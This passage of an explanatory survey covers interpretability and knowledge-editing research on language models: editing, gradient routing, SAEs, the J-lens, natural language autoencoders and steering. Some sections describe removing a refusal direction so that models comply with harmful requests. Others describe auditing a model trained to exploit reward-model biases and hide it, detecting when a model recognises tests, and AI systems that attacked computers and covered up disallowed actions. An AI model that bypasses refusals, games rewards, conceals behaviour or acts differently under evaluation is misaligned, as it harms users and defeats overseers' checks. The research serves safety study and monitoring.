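"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested all five tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning. On average, the choice of layer alone explained only 58.5% of the variance in edit success. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but adding it never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most informative when fine-tuning was used for fact forcing, a task that uses the same noisy input as tracing. Even there, it was best to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

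These experiments used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites later work with the same result in more models, and proposes choosing the layer from the gradients of the old and new answers instead of by tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing results match the best layers to edit closely in one diffusion language model but weakly in another.

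### How an edit overrides a fact from another layer

Tracing and editing can both work correctly and still point to different layers. Suppose the model's preference for "Seattle" over "Paris" is the sum of what the MLPs add at the last subject token. In the clean run, layer 15 adds +3 and the other layers add nothing. When the subject is damaged, layer 15 adds nothing too. Restoring layer 15's clean output in the damaged run recovers the whole preference, while restoring layer 5's recovers none, so tracing correctly picks out layer 15.

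If we now edit layer 5 so that it adds −5 for this subject, the total becomes −2 and the model answers "Paris", although layer 15 still adds its +3 for "Seattle". Tracing measured which layer carried the answer in one run, while the edit showed what a different layer could contribute after its weights changed. Many layers can contribute enough to change the answer, because the residual stream keeps whatever a layer adds.

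The effects of real layers don't simply add up, because each layer's output depends on what earlier layers wrote. Hase and colleagues offer the override explanation as a hypothesis, in which many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. But they also note that swapping the order of a Transformer's layers damages it badly, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream. They leave open why it matters so little for editing.

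Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) report a case in *KnowledgeDebugger* that fits the hypothesis. They used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany, and looked at which words ranked highest in the residual stream after each layer. Before the edit, the first word connected with South Africa entered the top ten at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already in first place at layer 24, so the model gave the new answer but did not reach it the same way as the old one.

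### What a successful edit proves

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, built a case in which a successful edit does not show where a model stores something, although researchers often treat it as confirmation. They started from an earlier method that uses probes to pick the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose activations best separate true answers from false ones. Adding a mean-difference vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this is good evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

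Wang and Veitch then replaced the mean difference with the best edit they could find, a rank-one change to the attention output that was restricted to a given set of heads and trained on pairs of true and false answers. Editing the random heads this way worked about as well as editing the chosen ones, and both worked about as well as training the attention outputs in every layer. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five matched the full result, and none of those five had high probe scores.

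A successful edit proves that changing that location is enough to change the output, but not that the location held the original information or that other locations would have worked less well. A failed edit is weak evidence too, because the random heads seemed useless until someone found a better edit for them. Wang and Veitch studied a broad behavior in attention heads rather than single facts in MLPs, but ROME's success at nearly every layer of GPT-J raises the same problem for facts.

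Comparing the best possible edits at several locations would give stronger evidence of where a fact is stored. So would removing part of the network and checking that the model can't easily relearn what it lost. Tracing still helps choose which token to edit, since ROME works best at the last token of the subject.

### Traced layers move with the wording

The location that tracing finds is also unstable. Benz and colleagues traced one fact in GPT-2 XL with three prompts. They got layer 16 from "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 from "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 from "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Rewording a prompt about the Space Needle moved the result from layer 18 to layer 14. These are a handful of cases, not a statistical test, and the traces tended to fall in the same broad region. They suggest that tracing can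 find a region of the network but not a single layer, which is a problem for an editor like ROME that changes only one layer. Further training can also move the trace's peak. Kwon and colleagues found it at layer 8 in a Qwen3 base model and at layer 14 in the version trained to follow instructions.

The variation is more systematic for rules. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, collected 200 rules from mathematics and physics and wrote each in three forms. For example, a false version of the geometric mean appears as a formula, √(a + b), as a description, "the square root of the sum of the numbers", and as an instance, √(16 + 9) = 5. They traced each form separately in four models:

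| Model | Formula and description peak | Instance peaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Layers 2–4 | Layers 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | Layers 3–5 | Layers 12–14 |
| Llama 3 8B | Layers 7–9 | Layers 15–16 |

A model can therefore use different layers to state a rule and to apply it. Wang and colleagues used this result to build an editor that makes one MEMIT-style change in the early layers for the formula and description, and another in the middle layers for the instance. Averaged over the four models, it beat the strongest earlier editor by 50 percentage points on a measure of whether all three forms agree, and by 14 points on applying the new rule to numbers.

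Tracing seems to have guided editing here, contrary to the conclusion of Hase and colleagues, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of layers. The earlier editors changed one form at a time, while the new one changed all three, which alone should help the forms agree. A more direct test would swap the two layer groups and keep everything else the same.

### Different kinds of learning favor different layers

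People may want to add more than facts and rules to a model. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B five kinds of things, with 25 items of each kind. They froze the model and trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to its weight matrices, either in all 32 layers or only in an early, middle or late block of layers. They measured acquisition, which is accuracy on direct and reworded questions about an item; transfer, which is accuracy on new situations where the item should apply; and boundedness, which is how often the model correctly leaves the new knowledge unused.

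The table shows the block that did best overall for each kind of learning, with its scores in percent. The scores for training all layers are in parentheses.

| What the model learned | Best block | Acquisition | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new word for a known concept | Early | 97.2 (99.7) | 40.6 (84.9) |
| A new fact | Late | 52.1 (89.6) | 63.1 (82.0) |
| When to apply a policy | Middle | 88.0 (94.0) | 90.4 (94.2) |
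| What causes what | Middle | 98.5 (100.0) | 68.0 (80.2) |
| A procedure with ordered steps | Middle | 75.6 (82.7) | 62.4 (68.7) |

The early block gave the worst results for new facts, with 32.4% acquisition and 20.4% transfer. ROME, by contrast, works best in early-to-middle layers. The models and methods differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the best location depends on the editing method as well as the content being written.

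Training all layers usually gave the highest accuracy, partly because it trained more parameters. Most of the patterns remained when Ramnauth and Scassellati equalized the number of trainable parameters. However, the model overused what it had learned less often when only a small block of layers was trained. It correctly avoided using a new word in 68.0% of cases after training the early block, compared with 39.7% after training all layers. For policies, training the late block was slightly better than training the middle block for teaching the action (93.1% acquisition), but training the middle block was much better for teaching when not to take it.

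In all five models that Ramnauth and Scassellati tested, each from a different family, late layers worked better than early ones for transferring facts. Other patterns were less consistent, and differences between models explained more of the variation in the profiles (34.2%) than the kind of learning did (25.0%). The researchers warn against reading the results as a map of separate modules. The results show where a certain kind of training works, not where the model already keeps its knowledge.

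### Choosing the location during training

It is hard to find where a trained model stores something, so one alternative is to choose the location before training starts. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which data.

In ordinary training, the model makes a prediction, and backpropagation works out how each weight should change to reduce the error. Gradient routing leaves the prediction alone and puts a mask on the backward step. For an activation a and a mask m, the layer passes on

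x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The value of x is always a, so the prediction is unchanged. With m = 1 the weights behind the activation learn from the example as usual, and with m = 0 they learn nothing from it through that activation. The researcher chooses m according to the data.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter Transformer so that, whenever the next word was "California", only the first entry of the residual stream passed gradients back in layers 6 to 18. They could then make the model write about California by adding a number to that entry. The entry was also associated with "Sacramento" and "Oregon", although they had not restricted the gradients for those words.

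They call this spread absorption. Routing creates a feature in the chosen place, and that feature also helps predict related text that has no label. Because the feature already reduces the error on that text, training does less to teach the rest of the network the same thing. Absorption is the main argument for routing over the simpler option of deleting unwanted text before training, because people always miss some of the unwanted text.

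To remove a skill, Cloud and colleagues use three steps:

1. Expand: add extra neurons to some layers.
2. Route: train from scratch, and for chosen tokens in the unwanted text reduce or even reverse the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers.
3. Ablate: delete the extra neurons, then briefly train on wanted text to repair the damage.

They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories, where the unwanted stories mentioned forests or trees. When only some of the unwanted stories were labeled, routing made the model worse at them than filtering out the labeled ones did, but it also made the model somewhat worse at other stories. When all the unwanted stories were labeled, the model trained on filtered data was the hardest to retrain to produce them.

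The results on a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, were less clear-cut. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 MLP neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss (the average prediction error) by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary text, so most of the initial effect was general damage. Some of the removal lasted after the model was repaired and then retrained on just two virology documents, with the loss 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

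### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method so that it damages the rest of the model less. Before training, they reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. They then sort the training text into three groups and treat each differently:

- Text labeled as unwanted goes through the whole network. Before the update, they set the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero, so only the reserved weights learn from it.
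- Text without a confident label trains all the weights normally.
- Text labeled as wanted goes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.

After training, the reserved weights are permanently set to zero. The older method masks activation gradients, which also distorts the gradients that reach earlier parts of the network. Masking weight gradients instead avoids this.

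Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology (3.7% of the text) as the unwanted subject. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. After they removed these parts, the model's loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model trained with 99% less compute. The equivalent reduction in compute was 38% for medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and about 5% for general topics.

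Filtering out the biology articles gave 95% or 96% on biology, whether or not the neighboring fields were filtered too. But filtering those fields led to a 67% penalty on them, compared with 38% for masking. Filtering did better than masking on general topics, because the compute it saved went to them.

They then retrained the model on biology. It took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, to match a model that had never lost the knowledge. That is roughly two-thirds as much text as all the biology in the training set. Retraining also took 350 steps with the strict filter, and 325 with the weak one. A model treated with RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on unwanted text, recovered in 50 steps. Needing 350 steps to recover is much better evidence of removal than a changed answer would be.

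The appendix reports that the model was already poor at biology before the reserved weights were removed, with a compute penalty of 85%. The default method therefore works partly by preventing the model from learning the subject, rather than by storing it in known weights and then removing them. With looser masking and more reserved neurons, the penalty was 30% before removal and 88% after. This is closer to real localization, but the removal is less thorough.

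Absorption worked well in a separate test with English and Spanish stories. When 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabeled, the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Unlabeled Spanish text also produced its largest relative updates in the reserved weights, as the absorption argument predicts.

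All these models are small, and loss only indirectly measures what a person could do with the model. After removal, a user can also still supply the missing information in the prompt. Larger tests have followed. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) trains several removable modules in one run and finds that removing them closely matches data filtering as models grow. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to adapters on finished models, with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning.

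### Engram: a separate memory for lookup

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, changed the architecture itself. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, add a module called Engram to two layers of a Transformer. At each token, the module uses the last two and the last three tokens to look up vectors in large tables learned during training. After "Princess of Wales", for example, it looks up entries for "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales". A hash function picks the rows, so different phrases sometimes share a row.

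The lookup doesn't depend on the rest of the text, so a gate decides how much of the result to use. If e is the vector from the tables and h is the current residual stream, the gate is

α = σ(norm(h)·norm(W_K e) / √d)

where σ squeezes the value to between 0 and 1, norm rescales a vector and d is its width. The module adds α·W_V e to the stream, along with a short convolution over neighboring tokens. When the phrase doesn't fit the context, α falls toward zero.

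Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the tables, and switched the module off after training. The model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, with the lowest result on TriviaQA. It kept 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the module is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. The contrast is large, but some of the loss may come from disruption, because the model never ran without the module in training. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore report only the two extremes. The lookup also does work that early layers normally do, such as recognizing that "Princess", "of" and "Wales" together name one person. If the model no longer recognizes the name, it can't recall facts about her, even if they are stored elsewhere.

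A comparison with a second model of the same total size but without lookup tables supports this caution. That model scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, against 50.7% for the model with Engram. The gap was wider on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, at 50.9% against 55.9%. The tables changed where the model does part of its recall much more than how much it can recall.

Released models now use this design. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram in blocks 2 and 15, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026). This makes it practical to edit only the tables, as *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does. Editing them is difficult because they store phrases, not facts. "The employer of Alex" and "Where does Alex" use different entries at "Alex", so an edit to one may not affect the other. Unrelated sentences also use common entries such as "of Alex".

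Cai and colleagues have the model reword each fact several times. As in ROME, they search for a change at the last subject token that produces the new answer, here in the module's output and shared by all the wordings. They then spread it over the table entries by minimizing

‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

Each row of A marks which entries a wording uses, B holds the changes needed, and the rows uⱼ of U are the updates to the entries. The penalty λⱼ is higher for short or frequent phrases. If one wording uses a rare entry with a penalty of 0.1 and a common one with a penalty of 1, the update to the rare entry is ten times as large.

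On CounterFact, the edits scored 99.5% on the edited prompts, 97.0% on rewordings and 85.2% on neighboring facts, which the unedited model got right 86.8% of the time. The best competing editor scored 67.1% on rewordings. These scores don't prove that the tables held the original facts, since an edit there could override an answer from elsewhere, as a ROME edit can. This matters less to someone who only wants to correct the model. The lookup rule fixes in advance which entries a phrase will use, so the editor can find them without tracing.

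## Reading concepts as directions in activation space

Another line of work studies how a model's activations represent concepts, without changing the weights. Most of it relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each high-level concept as a direction in activation space. Without some version of this hypothesis, researchers would have little reason to expect a probe or a steering vector to work.

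Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes a two-part statement of the idea by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. The first part is that concepts combine by addition, so the activation for informally written feedback contains a vector for feedback plus a vector for informal style. The second is that strength scales with length. If a text is probably about Monday but the reference is ambiguous, the Monday vector in the activation is shorter. Together they give

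x ≈ b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

where x is the activation, b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is the unit vector for a concept and each sᵢ is that concept's strength. If b is zero and the directions are perpendicular, the dot product d₁·x gives s₁ exactly. If they overlap, the reading picks up other concepts. With d₁·d₂ = 0.2, a text with s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 5 gives a reading of 1 for a concept that is absent.

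### The refusal direction

Refusal is the best-known example. Arditi and colleagues (2024) ran 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and took the mean difference between the two sets of activations. With r as the unit vector in that direction, they removed its component from every activation:

x′ = x − (r·x)r

The models then complied with harmful requests they had refused before. Adding the vector made them refuse harmless requests. The researchers could also make the removal permanent by changing the weight matrices that write to the residual stream, so that no layer could write along r.

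Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later searched for refusal directions by gradient descent and found several that work independently in the same model, as well as cones of directions that all control refusal. The direction r still controls refusal, but this doesn't show that the model represents refusal along a single line.

### Sparse autoencoders

To compute a mean difference, researchers need texts sorted by a concept chosen in advance, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from unsorted activations. Researchers usually justify using SAEs by appealing to superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. A single neuron would then respond to several unrelated things, as one in an early image model did to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

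An SAE first passes the activation x through an encoder:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

The vector f has many more entries than x, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is a learned direction and each entry of f is its strength, so the decoder has the same form as the hypothesis. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

with the columns of W_d held to unit length. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of f to zero so that a few features account for each activation.

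The penalty reduces the measured strength of a concept and can remove weak concepts entirely. Suppose an activation lies exactly along one learned direction with strength a. The best value of f minimizes (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 5 comes out as 4.5 and one of strength 0.4 comes out as zero. Some later versions avoid the shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries.

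Researchers check an SAE by measuring how much of the activations' variance it reconstructs, reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and steering with the feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. When they held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

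Individual successes like this don't show that SAE features match the directions that other methods find. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested this on 950 concepts, using four steering methods at five layers of a Gemma-2 model with 2 billion parameters. If a steering vector encodes its concept, breaking the vector down with an SAE should rank the matching feature near the top. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Either the steering vectors work without encoding the concept, or the SAE's features don't capture it properly, and this test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

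### The Jacobian lens

The simplest way to turn a middle-layer activation into words is the logit lens, which multiplies it by the matrix the model uses to score output tokens. This assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last layer, which is roughly true near the end of the network but much less so earlier. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

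A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here its entries give how much each number in the final layer's activation changes when one number in a middle layer's activation changes slightly. For layer ℓ, the researchers average these matrices over 1,000 prompts, over every token position t, and over every position t′ from t onward:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The lens then ranks the vocabulary by

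softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where W_U is the output matrix. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction that belongs to one token. Averaging over prompts is what separates words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later, from words it happens to produce in one context.

Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check that the model uses this intermediate step, the researchers swap it for another. They put the vectors for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix V, compute the activation's coordinates c = V†h with the pseudoinverse V†, exchange the two coordinates to get c′, and write the result back:

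h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

If the two vectors are the first two axes of a three-dimensional space and h = (3, 0.5, 2), then h′ = (0.5, 3, 2). The swap leaves everything outside the two directions unchanged. After the swap, Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Over 50 prompts of this kind, the swap put the matching new answer first in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the "spider" vector doesn't simply contain some of the answer "8". The researchers also applied the same swap to different questions, for example replacing France with China in prompts about its capital, language and continent. Across 16 such question types, covering countries, months, animals and number words, the swap gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials,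 and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

The lens shows only a small part of an activation, which the researchers call the J-space. It is the part that a few J-lens vectors, typically up to 25, can express. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, yet it had most of the effect on reasoning. For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers built a mean-difference probe for the unspoken intermediate answer and split it into a J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the final answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for swapping the rest, which held most of the variance. The 28% fell to 6% when they also held the relevant J-space coordinates fixed.

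Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. In a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer about a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish when it had to extend it. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width although no number appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how many characters a line had. So a concept's absence from the lens is poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

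The lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of the network, and it covers only concepts that have single-token names. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version called the J++ lens. It clusters the activations at each layer, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and learns a weight for each. In practice, the weighting mostly discards clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens finds intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than the original lens.

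The vocabulary limit is still a problem for steering. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) built steering vectors for a small Qwen3 model from a few words related to each behavior. The vectors worked well for writing in capitals or speaking in an odd style, but were brittle for complex behaviors that a few words don't describe.

The J-lens has also renewed interest in single neurons. SAEs were trained mainly because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the J-lens to examine what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. One Llama neuron responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, which are unrelated subjects, but it adds "John" each time. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron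 added two unrelated concepts at once.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition in image models, and that ordinary architectural flaws caused much of the mixing. With better architectures, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models generally, researchers will need learned dictionaries less, though a single neuron's output vector is still a direction.

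### Natural language autoencoders

SAE features and J-lens tokens both come from fixed lists. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only that description and predicts the activation from it. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned affine map turns the final token's activation at that layer into the reconstruction.

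With h as the original activation and z as the description, training minimizes the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients can't pass through the words the verbalizer picks, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its description leads to a smaller error.

This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two models could develop a private code, and some early runs did degenerate into garbled text. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of the text before each activation, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far in its choice of words. The reconstructions explained about 30% to 40% of the variance after training on the summaries, and 60% to 80% after full training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered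 the explained variance only slightly, so most of the information is in their ordinary meaning.

A description can allow good reconstruction and still contain false statements. The verbalizer often invents details, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentions. Statements about the general theme are more reliable, as are those that recur at several nearby tokens. Deleting true statements hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual statement is true.

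Researchers can test a description causally by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match, converted both descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then switched to endings such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd. In a second test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Steering with a description edited from "reward" to "penalty" made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. This result is stronger because the edit didn't contain the word it was meant to produce.

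Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized tests without mentioning them in its responses. They described 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions (2 of 50). The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model's responses never mentioned being tested. Steering the model toward or away from a representation of being tested moved the rate in the expected direction. The rate is useful for comparisons, but it isn't the probability that the model has recognized a test. On a blackmail scenario, it was lower than the rate at which responses explicitly mentioned that the scenario might be a test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

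The most practical test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide this. AI agents with an NLA could find the cause of its behavior without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for single biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, whose training had included documents describing these biases, so some of its descriptions may draw on its own weights instead of the activation it was given.

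### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt trained steering vectors by gradient descent in widely used language models and found two violations of the linear hypothesis. In the first experiment, a single direction v steered for four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment. The scale of the vector alone determined the task, so α₁v steered only for the first task, α₂v only for the second, and so on. This contradicts the idea that a longer vector means more of the same concept. In the second experiment, v₁ and v₂ each steered for their own task, but v₁ + v₂ steered for an unrelated third task. This contradicts the idea that adding vectors combines their concepts.

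A network with ReLU neurons can do both. Let s be an activation's length along v, and let later layers compute

ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

This is zero up to s = 1, reaches 1 at s = 2, and is zero again from s = 3 onward. Four such bumps at different lengths, each linked to a different behavior, would give one vector four uses.

The second result occurs when v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), and three neurons compute ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x + y − 1) from an activation (x, y). v₁ activates only the first neuron, v₂ activates only the second, and their sum, (1, 1), activates only the third. These toy networks show that simple networks can produce such results, but they are not Hewitt's explanation of what happens in a large model.

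The experiments show that a direction's meaning can change with its strength, and that two vectors that work separately can't always be safely added. Anyone who combines steering vectors, or increases the strength of one, therefore has to test the result. The experiments also weaken successful steering as evidence that a vector represents a concept, much as Wang and Veitch's trained edits did for attention heads.

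These results don't refute the weaker claim that some concepts have linear representations, as Hewitt acknowledges. They also don't show that a model uses these directions on ordinary text, because an optimizer searched for vectors with exactly these properties. Hewitt rejects the idea that such vectors are less natural than mean differences or SAE features, and points out that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better. That is a good reason to use them for steering, but it doesn't establish how the model itself encodes sentiment. The answer to that question depends partly on whether the model's own activations ever reach the lengths and combinations at which the effect appears.

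### When steering vectors fail

Even ordinary steering vectors often shift behavior in the right direction on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the activations that predict this, testing the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. The vector for each behavior was the average difference in activations between paired responses, one that showed the behavior and one that didn't.

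Two geometric measures predicted how reliably a vector would steer. One is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between the individual differences and their average. If two differences are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with it. If they are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), the average is (0.1, 0.3) and the similarity is only 0.32. This second average combines differences that point in nearly opposite directions, so it is unlikely to work well for either example.

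The other measure is separability, which is the distance along the steering direction between activations with and without the behavior, relative to the spread within each group. Better-separated behaviors were easier to steer. A researcher can easily compute both measures before using a vector to check whether it is likely to steer poorly.

Changing the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun compared seven types of prompt, which produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well and tended to fail on the same behaviors. Braun concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviors that the model represents nonlinearly. The evidence is consistent with this, but it consists of correlations in one older model on two-choice questions. A behavior could also be hard to steer because its dataset mixes several behaviors under one label.

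### Anthropic's change of priorities

The largest interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it was moving from reverse-engineering models toward solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but it now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

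One reason to read activations is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misconduct. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense.

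## The same experiments in Mamba, hybrid and diffusion models

The facts traced so far were in Transformers that read text from left to right. Their MLPs seem to retrieve a fact at the last token of the subject, and attention carries it to the end of the prompt. Mamba has neither MLPs nor attention, so it can be used to test whether this pattern depends on them. Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated the tracing and ROME experiments on Mamba-2.8b and on Pythia-2.8b, a Transformer of about the same size.

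### Tracing facts in Mamba

The tracing used 400 facts. To corrupt a prompt, the researchers replaced the subject instead of adding noise to it. For example, "Michael Jordan professionally played" became "Pelé professionally played", which changes the answer from basketball to soccer. Both prompts are ordinary text, so this method avoids the unnatural activations that noise can produce.

As in GPT, restoring the residual stream brought back the answer at two sites, the last subject token in early and middle layers and the last prompt token in late layers. The change between them was abrupt. Up to layer 46 only the subject token's vector mattered, and after that the last prompt token's vector restored almost the whole answer. The division was less sharp in Pythia.

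The results for individual parts were harder to match with a Transformer's. A MambaBlock computes its output as o = W_o(s ⊗ g), where s comes from the convolution and the recurrence and g is the gate. Restoring s over ten neighboring layers had a strong effect only at the late site, much as attention does in GPT. Restoring o had a strong effect at both sites. The gate had a very weak effect, which was larger at the early site than at the late one. No part of Mamba behaves like the MLP outputs in Pythia, which matter at the early site and not at the late one.

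To find out which part is responsible, Sen Sharma and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last subject token while holding s, g or o at that token to its corrupted values. Up to about layer 27, holding any one of the three removed much of the effect. Holding o removed the most, followed by g and then s. This suggests that W_o is responsible, but the ranking is partly due to the architecture. The block computes o from s and g, so holding o fixed also stops changes in s and g from affecting the output.

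### Editing facts in Mamba

In a Transformer, ROME edits the MLP's output matrix. The nearest equivalent in Mamba is W_o, which also takes a widened vector and writes the result to the residual stream. The researchers also tried editing W_a, which feeds the convolution and recurrence, and W_g, which produces the gate. They edited each matrix at every layer, using the first 2,000 CounterFact cases.

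They combined efficacy, paraphrase score and specificity into a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. For example, scores of 100, 100 and 25 have an ordinary average of 75 but a harmonic mean of 50.

Edits to each of the three matrices scored high over a range of early and middle layers. Edits to W_a in early layers generalized poorly to rewordings, and edits to W_g suddenly failed at some middle layers. Edits to W_o had the best overall score and the best results on rewordings. Scores for W_g and W_o fell after about layer 43. That fits the tracing, because an edit at the subject's last token can't change the answer once later tokens have received the old information.

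These results show that ROME works without an MLP. They are weaker evidence about which matrix originally stored the facts, since the edit worked in three different matrices at many layers. Hase and colleagues found the same ambiguity in GPT-J.

### Linear relations

Tracing shows where a fact matters but not how the model gets from the subject to the answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested whether this step is roughly linear. Let F(s, r) be everything the model computes between the subject's vector s (here a residual-stream vector, not the block's internal s) and its final vector for a relation r, such as the sport a person plays. They replaced it with

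F(s, r) ≈ βJs + b

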